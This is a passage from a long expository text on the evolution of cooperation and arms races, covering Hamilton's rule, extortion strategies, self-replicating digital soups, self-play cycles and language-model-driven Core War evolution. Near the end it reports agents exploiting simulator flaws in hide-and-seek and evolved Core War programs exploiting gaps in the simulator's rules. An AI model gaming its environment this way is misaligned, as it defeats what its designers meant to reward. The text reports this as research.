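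Shannon, in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, found long calm periods and sudden change over a wide range of settings, so the pattern is probably not a quirk of the settings Lindgren used. It was absent without adaptation, which makes chance, in the form of genetic drift, an unlikely cause.

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolved probabilistic strategies and found that whether the population ended up cooperating or defecting could depend on the mutation rate, the rate at which new players replaced old ones, or the length of memory. All three affect how well a player can predict its opponent. Lindgren's follow-up, *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models* (1997), shows that populations spread out in space usually avoid constant defection, even when a fixed number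 of rounds makes it the only equilibrium.

### Hamilton's rule and Nowak's five mechanisms

Repeated play cannot help agents that never meet the same partner twice. The biologist William Hamilton described a route in 1964 that needs no memory. A gene for helping can spread if the individuals who receive the help tend to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly the probability that they share a gene by descent. If helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three, it pays to help a full sibling (r = 1/2) but not a first cousin (r = 1/8).

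In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms by which selection can favour cooperation and derived a simple condition for each. The last column of the table uses the same example, with a benefit of three and a cost of one.

| Mechanism | Who gets the help | Condition | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
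| Direct reciprocity | A partner who may return it | w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again | Chance above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Someone with a good reputation | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing that reputation | Chance above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Neighbours on a network | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | Members of the same group | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n less than twice m |

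In all five mechanisms, cooperators receive more of the help than they would in a well-mixed population of strangers. The conditions come from simplified models and can fail when the details change. The rule for groups assumes that selection is weak and that groups seldom split. The rule for networks holds if an agent dies at random and its neighbours then compete for the empty place. If agents instead reproduce in proportion to fitness and each offspring replaces a random neighbour, the network no longer helps cooperators, so a choice that a programmer could easily treat as a technicality can change the outcome.

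### Robots that share with relatives

Hamilton's rule is hard to test on animals because researchers can seldom measure the costs and benefits, let alone set them. With robots they can do both. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a foraging task for groups of ten small wheeled robots. A robot can push a small token to a white wall alone, which earns it one unit of fitness. A large token takes at least two robots and earns one unit for every member of the group. Two robots that push a large token therefore produce ten units, but each gains no more than it could have earned alone with a small one.

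When there were only large tokens, the robots evolved to work together to push them. When there were tokens of both sizes, groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, while related robots pushed the large ones at the expense of their own fitness, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule numerically on simulated robots. Each robot could keep the food it collected or share it with the rest of its group, and the researchers varied both the relatedness within groups and the ratio of cost to benefit. Hamilton's rule correctly predicted how closely related the robots had to be before sharing evolved. The rule could have failed, because its usual derivation assumes weak selection and effects that add up, whereas one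 mutation in a robot's neural network can change several behaviours at once.

Reciprocity did much worse with robots. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired each of 100 robots with either a clone of itself or a random partner, and ran each version ten times for 500 generations. Clones evolved to help each other often. Unrelated robots helped less than they would have by accident, so they were avoiding it. Giving unrelated robots a memory did not lead to reciprocity, because many mutations had to accumulate before a robot could return a favour. In most models of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one or two mutations are enough to turn a defector into tit for tat. This is a good reason not to expect reciprocity to appear as easily among more complicated agents as in those models.

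### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent in the repeated game to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. A player needs to remember only the previous round to use one, and an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage against it.

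The strategy below guarantees its user, the extortioner, a surplus three times the opponent's, where surplus is the average score above the 1 point for mutual defection. The third column gives the extortioner's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it cooperated in the last round.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
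|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long match the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes must average to zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column also averages to zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour affects how often each row occurs, but not this ratio.

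If the opponent always defects, both it and the extortioner get 1 point a round. The opponent can do better only by cooperating, and does best by cooperating every time. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. It averages 3.73 points a round, more than it could get from mutual cooperation, and the opponent averages 1.91.

Other strategies in the same family can fix the opponent's score at any value between 1 and 3, though no player can fix its own. Tit for tat is also in this family: it is the extortion strategy with a factor of one, so both players get the same score.

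Press and Dyson concluded that the outcome depends on whether the extortioner's opponent understands what is going on. They simulated opponents that changed their strategy in small steps, keeping the steps that raised their own score. With an extortion factor of five, all ten opponents they show ended up scoring 1.59 points, while the extortioner got its maximum of 3.94. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate to try to get a fairer split, although this lowers both players' scores.

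### Winning every match is not enough

The "evolutionary" opponent in those calculations is a single player improving its own score. Press and Dyson acknowledge that evolution in a population is different. An extortioner that reproduces will meet more and more extortioners. Two extortioners soon reach mutual defection and stay there, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected.

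Among unconditional cooperators, a rare extortioner with a factor of three earns 3.73 points while the cooperators earn 3 from each other, so extortion spreads. But extortioners earn only 1 against each other, while cooperators earn 1.91 against them. The spread therefore stops when extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, where both types earn the same on average. The Hawk–Dove game has the same kind of balance.

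A better strategy can drive zero-determinant strategies extinct. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, took one that fixes every opponent's score at 2 and played it against win-stay, lose-shift. It won each match by about 2.45 points to 2, but it also held copies of itself to 2 points, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earned 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore had the higher average score in any mixture of the two, and it drove the zero-determinant strategy extinct even when that strategy started with 90% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individual players gave the same result.

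The score-fixing strategy did beat some opponents, including a forgiving one that Adami and Hintze call the general cooperator. Its advantage was tiny, 2.125 points against 2.11, and disappeared when strategies could mutate. In 40 runs that began with only the score-fixing strategy, its descendants evolved into general cooperators because most mutations destroyed the exact probabilities it relied on.

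An exploiter can still succeed if it recognises its own kind, cooperates with them and exploits everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculated that with a reliable identifying tag, the score-fixing strategy would defeat constant defectors if it started with more than 20% of the population. They expected the advantage to be brief, since other strategies could evolve to copy the tag or recognise their own kind too.

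Players can also identify each other by their moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies to compete in populations. Some strategies evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise one another. The strategies with handshakes were the best at keeping invaders out, while the best invaders were strategies trained to earn as many points as possible. Strategies that recognise each other this way cooperate with their own type but not with outsiders, so a high rate of cooperation in a population is weak evidence of how its members would treat a newcomer.

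### When the payoffs evolve too

In all these models the experimenter fixes the payoffs. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let the payoffs evolve as well. Their players can cooperate at a cost C, which gives the other player a benefit B. Cooperative strategies dominate while B and C stay fixed at their starting values of 3 and 1. Then mutations begin to change a player's own costs and benefits, and a larger benefit must come with a larger cost. In the main example, B rises by 1.25 for every increase of 1 in C.

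Cooperation collapsed after a series of changes that each benefited the player who made them. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns the benefit B minus the cost C per round, so selection favours mutants with larger values of both. When B rises from 3 to 8 and C from 1 to 5, mutual cooperation pays 3 instead of 2, but the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6. That ratio determines which cooperative strategies can keep defectors out. Win-stay, lose-shift, for instance, can resist invasion only while the ratio is above 2. Defectors eventually took over, and the average payoff often fell even though the reward for mutual cooperation had never been higher.

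The collapse also occurred when selection was weak and when mutations to payoffs were rarer than mutations to strategies. Whether cooperation collapsed depended much more on how costs and benefits were linked. If benefits could grow while costs stayed the same, cooperation remained stable. If costs rose faster than benefits, cooperative strategies became more common. In another version, a player whose partner defected could evolve to recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation again collapsed, but the game then stopped being a Prisoner's Dilemma. The population ended up with strategies that alternated between cooperating and defecting.

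## Can programs evolve cooperation and reproduction together?

In the usual models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experimenter's software adds up each player's points and gives the high scorers more offspring. If a program has to copy itself instead, the way it treats a partner can affect whether it reproduces at all. Since 2024, researchers at Google and several universities have studied this in worlds that start with random code, where hardly any program can reproduce at first. Tierra and Avida, by contrast, started with an ancestor that a person had written.

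### How random code starts copying itself

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs run in BFF, a language they created by extending the deliberately minimal Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the memory, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop.

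In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. The procedure itself doesn't score or copy programs, but running code can write anywhere in the string, so code in the first half can copy itself over the second. One evolved replicator does this with a loop that copies a byte and moves the pointers in opposite directions. This reverses the copy, but the replicator is a palindrome, so the copy still matches the original.

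Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The soup seldom contained a replicator from the start, since only three of 1,000 shorter runs ended in a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted one handwritten replicator. Takeovers were about as common without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

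Two years later, members of the same team revised that explanation. The original experiments had detected takeovers, not the first appearance of a replicator. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to more random bytes, and checks whether enough of the code survives five such steps. It let them compare the soup with simple guessing:

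| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, with a coin toss deciding whether each byte is an instruction | 450,000 |

The soup is better than blind guessing at producing replicators, but much worse once the guesses contain enough instructions. In a further test, Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that built longer copied strings from shorter ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Interaction therefore seems necessary for a replicator to spread, but not for one to arise.

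Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, and the shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes. No replicators arose in billions of executions, even in a variant where one needed only 25 bytes, although a planted replicator often took over.

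### Copying methods keep evolving

The next experiments used machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs arithmetic tasks. A program that solved its task had a 100% chance of being eligible for an interaction, minus any deduction for running slowly, while one that failed had a 30% chance. A program that solved its task still needed its own code to copy itself.

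The first successful replicators were long chains of paired instructions, each pair copying two bytes. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory and needs only a few bytes to set up. As they took over, the number of solved tasks rose again. LDIR replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because they tolerate mutations better, but this took longer. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, programs evolved a copying loop that used a simpler instruction. That loop consistently displaced the long chains only when there were tasks to solve.

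So a program's other activities can change how it reproduces. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) asked in *Tapes Together Strong* whether the way programs reproduce can, in turn, change how they treat each other.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in machine code

Their world holds 16,384 Z80 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes. In every epoch, each program receives 24 units of energy and a partner, chosen either at random from the whole population or from its four neighbours on a grid. The two programs share a 64-byte memory that wraps around, so running off one end leads back to the other. Each runs on its own virtual processor, starting at the beginning of its own code.

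Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program with more energy runs faster. If one program has 150 units and its partner has 50, the first has a 75% chance of executing the next instruction. A program can save up to 255 units between epochs. To reproduce, it has to write its code over its partner's before the computer separates the two halves.

The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but gives the thief only 80% of it. Suppose that copying uses 11 units of energy, the length of the shortest efficient replicator they wrote by hand, and that a thief takes 10 units per encounter. The thief then gains 8 units, and the other 2 are lost.

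| Energy gained by a program | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 10 = 3 |
| Steals | 24 − 11 + 8 = 21 | 24 − 11 + 8 − 10 = 11 |

Stealing gains an agent 8 more units whatever its partner does, but two agents that steal from each other get 11 each instead of the 13 they would get if neither stole. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the number of offspring were proportional to energy gained, thieves would take over a well-mixed population, as defectors do in the one-shot game.

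### Stealing stays rare

Jha and colleagues ran the world for six million epochs with random pairing, and stealing settled at a low level. This held for every size of theft they tried, and also when programs could choose how much to steal. The programs had no memory of earlier partners, so reciprocity cannot explain the result.

In one recorded encounter, a program that steals energy loses to its partner. The thief starts with 157 units of energy and the partner with 200. The thief's code is a loop that steals twice and jumps back to the start. After the first theft, the partner overwrites the first STEAL instruction. The thief steals again and pulls ahead on energy, 179 to 165. But when it jumps back to the start, the new bytes send it into the partner's half of the memory, where it lands on an instruction to halt. The partner then copies all 32 of its own bytes over the thief. Programs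 that steal less can enter such an encounter with more stored energy, which makes them more likely to act first.

Mutation might keep stealing rare merely by breaking the two-byte STEAL instruction. To test this, Jha and colleagues turned mutation off and put working replicators in 1% of a random soup and STEAL in a separately chosen 1%. During the million-epoch run, thieves survived but stayed below 20% of the population. They did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

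Starvation can explain that drop. A pair with no savings receives 48 units of energy in total. Each write uses one unit, and each theft destroys a fifth of the amount stolen. If a thief needs 11 writes to copy itself and steals 16 units with each write, copying uses 11 × (1 + 16/5) = 46.2 units, just within the supply. With thefts of 32 units, it would use 81.4, so the pair runs out of energy before the copy is finished. Jha and colleagues prove that when thieves starve in this way, selection locally favours programs that do not steal, though the proof replaces the pair's changing energy with its average.

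The proof does not cover the payoff table's smaller theft. Stealing 10 units with every write would use only 33 of the 48 available. For such cases there is only a conjecture that cooperators can recover from low numbers by saving energy. A cooperator that started with 24 units and saved 13 per encounter would reach the maximum of 255 after 18 successful encounters with other cooperators. The calculation behind the conjecture keeps each program's speed constant during an encounter, although a thief gets faster as it steals.

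Wasted energy alone is a poor explanation for what limits stealing. Jha and colleagues tested four theft efficiencies, from 25% to 95%, with six theft sizes, from 4 to 64 units, and ran each combination ten times. They shortened STEAL to a single byte to make it easier to evolve and harder to break. If waste were the main obstacle, thieves should have become more common as efficiency rose, but their share showed no clear dependence on efficiency. The correlation between the share of thieves and the amount a thief actually received was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers did not test perfectly efficient theft because it would remove the dilemma.

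In one variant, stealing spread to a large part of the population when pairing was local and thefts were fixed at 16 units. In this variant, the richer program always ran first, programs with more than 128 units received no free energy, and a new SHARE instruction let programs give energy away without loss. But sharing dominated when the simulator took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used, instead of from the program running it.

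### Unequal energy and shared tasks

The main experiments gave every program the same income. When income instead depended on a program's place on the grid, populations whose programs were paired at random got stuck with simple replicators that had little energy. Where programs interacted only with neighbours, populations did far better. Efficient replicators evolved in the rich areas first and then spread into poorer ones.

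This collapse was a loss of energy and complexity, not a return to stealing. The complexity measure also rises when copies of one program fill the soup. Even with equal incomes, local populations scored higher on complexity, but their programs were also more alike, so part of the higher score may reflect uniformity.

In another set of experiments, programs had to earn their energy by doing arithmetic. Each received a random number and could either add a fixed number of its own, the solo task, or add its partner's number, the joint task. Free energy was available only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold, such as a quarter of the maximum. The rewards formed a second Prisoner's Dilemma:

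| Reward for a program | Partner solves the joint task | Partner solves the solo task |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the joint task | 144 | 48 |
| Solves the solo task | 168 | 120 |

The programs evolved to favour the joint task anyway. Stealing increased for a while as they developed the more complicated code, then became rare again. They solved more joint tasks when they interacted with neighbours, and fewer tasks of either kind when free energy was plentiful.

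Solving the joint task with a stranger was also easier than it might sound, because a program could simply read its partner's number. When programs had to evolve their own way of passing the number on, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions increased.

### Changing when copying happens

Machine-code programs can steal, copy and overwrite in almost any order, which makes it hard to tell why stealing fails. Jha and colleagues therefore built a much simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. The computer pairs them at random, and one agent's strategy overwrites the other's. An agent's chance of overwriting the other's strategy is its share of the pair's energy.

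When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units, and when two defectors meet, each loses half a unit. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gains 3.5 units and the cooperator loses 2. The researchers kept these payoffs fixed and changed only the order of events.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units of energy each. If they play first and their new energy levels then set the odds of the contest, the defector has 13.5 units to the cooperator's 8 and wins 63% of the time. Defectors took over under this rule, even though they lost energy when they met each other.

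If the computer instead decides the contest before play but overwrites the loser afterwards, each agent has a 50% chance of winning. Energy stays where it is when a strategy is overwritten, so the winner's type ends up with both energy amounts, 13.5 and 8. The energy a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator is now as likely to go to a copy of the cooperator as to stay with the defector. Pairs of cooperators still gain energy and pairs of defectors still lose it, so cooperators entered later contests with more energy and cooperation took over.

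It also took over when overwriting came before play. Under this rule, reproduction turns each agent's partner into a copy of that agent just before they play, so every pair consists of two cooperators or two defectors and nobody is exploited. Reproduction therefore creates assortment, although Jha and colleagues present their results as cooperation without assortment because partners meet at random.

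Nowak's rule for networks likewise fails if an agent reproduces before a neighbour dies. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that in that case no starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors favours cooperation, at least under weak selection and when every agent has the same number of neighbours.

In a final version of the simple model, agents inherited their timing rule along with their strategy, and the winner of an energy contest applied its own rule to the encounter. Starting from an equal mix, cooperators took over when mutual defection drained energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population when mutual defection added energy.

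The model shows that timing can reverse which strategy wins, but not that timing kept stealing rare in the Z80 world. Testing this would require measuring when evolved programs copy themselves relative to when they steal, then changing the order. Jha and colleagues leave open what conditions would lead programs to evolve the order that favours defectors.

### What "cooperation" means here

A program counts as a cooperator if it does not execute STEAL while replicating. It may still erase its partner, as the winner did in the recorded encounter. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that cooperators are not harmless, but argue that not stealing energy is still cooperative because the partner can use that energy later.

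By then, however, the partner may be the cooperator's own offspring. A new copy inherits whatever energy remains in the half of the memory it occupies. If a program is about to overwrite its partner, stealing 10 units gives the parent 8 and leaves the offspring with 10 fewer. Not stealing then resembles leaving food for one's young, which Hamilton's rule can explain without cooperation between unrelated programs. A program may still benefit from stealing, because the extra energy can help it overwrite its partner first, and because its partner may overwrite it first.

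The payoff table is a simplification for the same reason. It measures energy, while selection acts on surviving copies. It also sets the energy needed for copying at 11 units, which is low compared with the recorded encounter. The winner there had used about 40 units of its own energy by the time it had copied all 32 bytes, well over what it receives in one epoch.

The researchers also chose the income of 24 units after trying values from 12 to 64. With too little energy, programs starved before they could replicate. With too much, they could get all they needed from the environment, so social behaviour no longer mattered.

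Every program could also read and rewrite all of its partner's code. Neither Tierra nor Avida lets a program rewrite a neighbour's code, so the winner of the recorded encounter could not have disabled the thief's loop there. Jha and colleagues suggest testing worlds between fully shared and fully private memory to find where stealing stops being self-defeating.

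## Does an arms race lead to one best strategy?

Digital agents often have to adapt to rivals that are evolving too. In Tierra, parasites did well until resistant hosts spread, and then a new parasite overcame the resistant hosts. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that conflicts like these drive evolution more than changes in the physical environment do. A species has to keep adapting just to hold its own against enemies that are adapting too, so on average its fitness stays the same. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

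In *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues describe three patterns that fit the Red Queen hypothesis. In an escalating arms race, both sides evolve more extreme traits, as when newts become more poisonous and the snakes that eat them become more resistant. In a chase, the victim keeps changing in new ways and the exploiter follows. Under fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types do better until they become common.

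In an arms race, one new type after another can take over the population, whereas fluctuating selection stops any type from taking over. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* points out that biologists call both patterns Red Queen dynamics. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name alone whether any type is taking over.

An arms race can also turn into fluctuating selection. Biologists saw this when they let a bacterium evolve alongside a virus that infects it. At first the bacterium became more resistant and the virus more infectious. But the bacterium's resistance came with growing drawbacks, and eventually the escalation stopped. New types of both kept replacing old ones, but neither side got stronger overall.

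Not every conflict keeps evolution going. Brockhurst and colleagues say that species competing for the same resource tend to diverge, which weakens the competition. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled an evolutionary game between three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of outcomes.

### Contests with and without a best player

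Whether an arms race can produce a single best strategy depends partly on the contest. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind worked out the mathematics for two-player games in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(v, w) be what player v wins on average against player w.

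A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, the player with the highest rating beats everyone else. A game is cyclic if each player's winnings average zero over all opponents, so a player who beats some opponents must lose to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

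Suppose there are three strategies, and each row of this table gives one strategy's winnings:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B wins | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C wins | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

Strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so none of the three is best. To measure how cyclic a game is, each strategy is rated by its average result against all strategies. The difference between two strategies' ratings is the transitive part of their match result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

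| Match | Winnings | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The last column is a game of rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win. C has the lowest rating but beats A, which has the highest, because the cyclic part of 3 is larger than the gap of 2 between their ratings. If the cyclic part were 1, A would beat both of the others.

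*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a study of how to train language models on human preferences, proves that there is only one way to make this split for a given set of opponents. But the ratings are average scores, so they depend on which opponents are included. If a second copy of C joins the three strategies, A's average falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 1, which gives B the highest rating even though no strategy has changed.

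### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The simplest method is to search repeatedly for a new agent that beats the latest one. This works in a transitive game because the winner always has the higher rating. In the game above, a search that starts with C finds B, then A, and then C again. Each new agent beats the one before it, but the ratings go from −1 to 0 to 1 and back to −1.

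A cycle can be hard to notice when only some of its agents have been seen. Anyone who had seen only A and B would conclude that A was better overall. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it is always possible that an agent that seems inferior is part of a cycle nobody has seen in full.

An evolving population can follow the same cycle. If agents reproduce according to their winnings, the shares of A, B and C in the replicator equation rise and fall in turn around a balance of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. In a finite population, however, one of the three eventually dies out by chance, and the stronger of the remaining two then takes over. A wins if C dies out first, B wins if A does, and C wins if B does. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the winner was the best strategy.

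Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, 4-4-2 beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-0-5, which beats 4-4-2. The last agent from self-play did worse than the populations from methods that kept earlier agents and trained new ones against a mixture of them. When the researchers counted all the agents self-play had produced, instead of only the last, it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods, so much of its disadvantage in this game came from discarding earlier agents.

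The best method trained agents only against opponents that they already beat or tied with. Training agents to fix their weaknesses makes them more alike, so the population covers a smaller range of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors.

### The spinning top

How much cycling matters may depend on how good the players are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people like to play are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. They argue that people enjoy games that reward practice and allow many styles, and that style matters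 less as players improve.

The cycles in the middle can be enormous. In a long game, players can use their early moves to send messages. Each strategy could have a number and encode it in its opening moves. Both players would then look up the two numbers in a shared table and play to produce the result listed there, even if one of them had to lose on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of all the strategies. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play one of these strategies, but their openings work much like the handshakes that Knight and colleagues saw evolve in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

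Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of these they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. All nine games had the expected shape. The players were a tiny sample of the possible strategies, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷.

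They then simulated a simple learning process in which the weakest strategy that beats a population on average repeatedly replaces the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled through the same strategies, but large enough ones reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one. Colonel Blotto differed from both because better players needed to mix more and more strategies.

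An arms race can lead to one best strategy if the variety of strategies shrinks as skill rises and the agents face a wide enough range of rivals. People selected chess and Go because they reward skill, but nobody selected the contests in worlds like Tierra that way, so there is less reason to expect variety to shrink there.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known arms race run by the AI company OpenAI. Neural networks were trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents trained by self-play, but they learned through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and did not evolve.

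At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps far away and lock them there.

The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. Agents also exploited small inaccuracies in the physics simulation. OpenAI said its developers had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

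The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned the sixth strategy, probably because one or two hiders often had too little time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues still expected no seventh strategy unless someone changed the environment, because agents could do only a limited range of things in it.

### Evolving Core War programs with a language model

A more direct test of whether arms races converge comes from *Digital Red Queen*, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, is deliberately simple:

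1. Start with one program, written by a person or by the language model.
2. Evolve a new program that does as well as possible in a battle with all the previous ones.
3. Add the winner to the list of opponents, leave the older programs as they are, and repeat.

Each pass through the second and third steps is a round. In some runs, the new program faced only the most recent champions.

Fitness rewards a program for surviving and for outliving its rivals. In a battle of N programs over T time steps, the fitness of program i is

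fitnessᵢ = Σ (N/T) × aᵢ / (number of programs alive)

where the sum runs over all time steps, and aᵢ is 1 while program i is alive and 0 afterwards. In effect, the survivors share N/T points at every step. If two programs both last the whole battle, each gets 1 point. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. The researchers averaged each result over 20 battles with random starting positions. One program defeats another if it has the higher fitness when only those two fight, so a program that merely stays alive can earn a tie.

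Within each round, the search uses MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It sorts programs into a grid by what they do and keeps only the best one in each cell. Here one axis is the number of parallel processes a program starts, and the other is how much of the memory it uses. At each step the computer picks a program from the grid at random, makes an altered copy, tests the copy in battle, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The copy stays if the cell is empty or the copy has a higher fitness than the program already there.

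A mediocre program can therefore survive if it does something unusual, and its descendants may turn out to be good. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs in a single cell, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

The language model makes the altered copies. It receives a short manual for Redcode, the language of Core War, along with an existing program and a request to change the program in ways that could improve it. It does not see the results of any battles. Its general knowledge of programming makes useful changes more likely than random mutation would. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, after larger models did not do significantly better in early trials.

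Unlike the programs in Tierra, these programs do not have to reproduce themselves, because the software copies the best ones and a formula defines their fitness. But they also exploited gaps in the simulator's rules, such as how it handled extremely large numbers, and the researchers had to modify it to stop them.

### Specialists and generalists

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. Each run had 1,000 steps and produced one specialist.

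| Programs | Share of the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One program straight from the language model | Defeats 1.7% on average |
| The best of eight such programs for each opponent | Together defeat 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists | Together defeat 89.1%, and defeat or tie with 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | Defeats or ties with 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% is the share of human programs that at least one specialist could match. It shows that the search could find a specialist to match almost any given opponent, but a typical specialist could not match most of the other human programs.

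Kumar and colleagues then did 96 runs of many rounds, starting each run from a different human-written program. They measured a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that it defeated or tied with. Evolution had not selected programs for their results against these 317. Average generality increased over the rounds. One program that the researchers chose as an example defeated 80.1% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4.4%.

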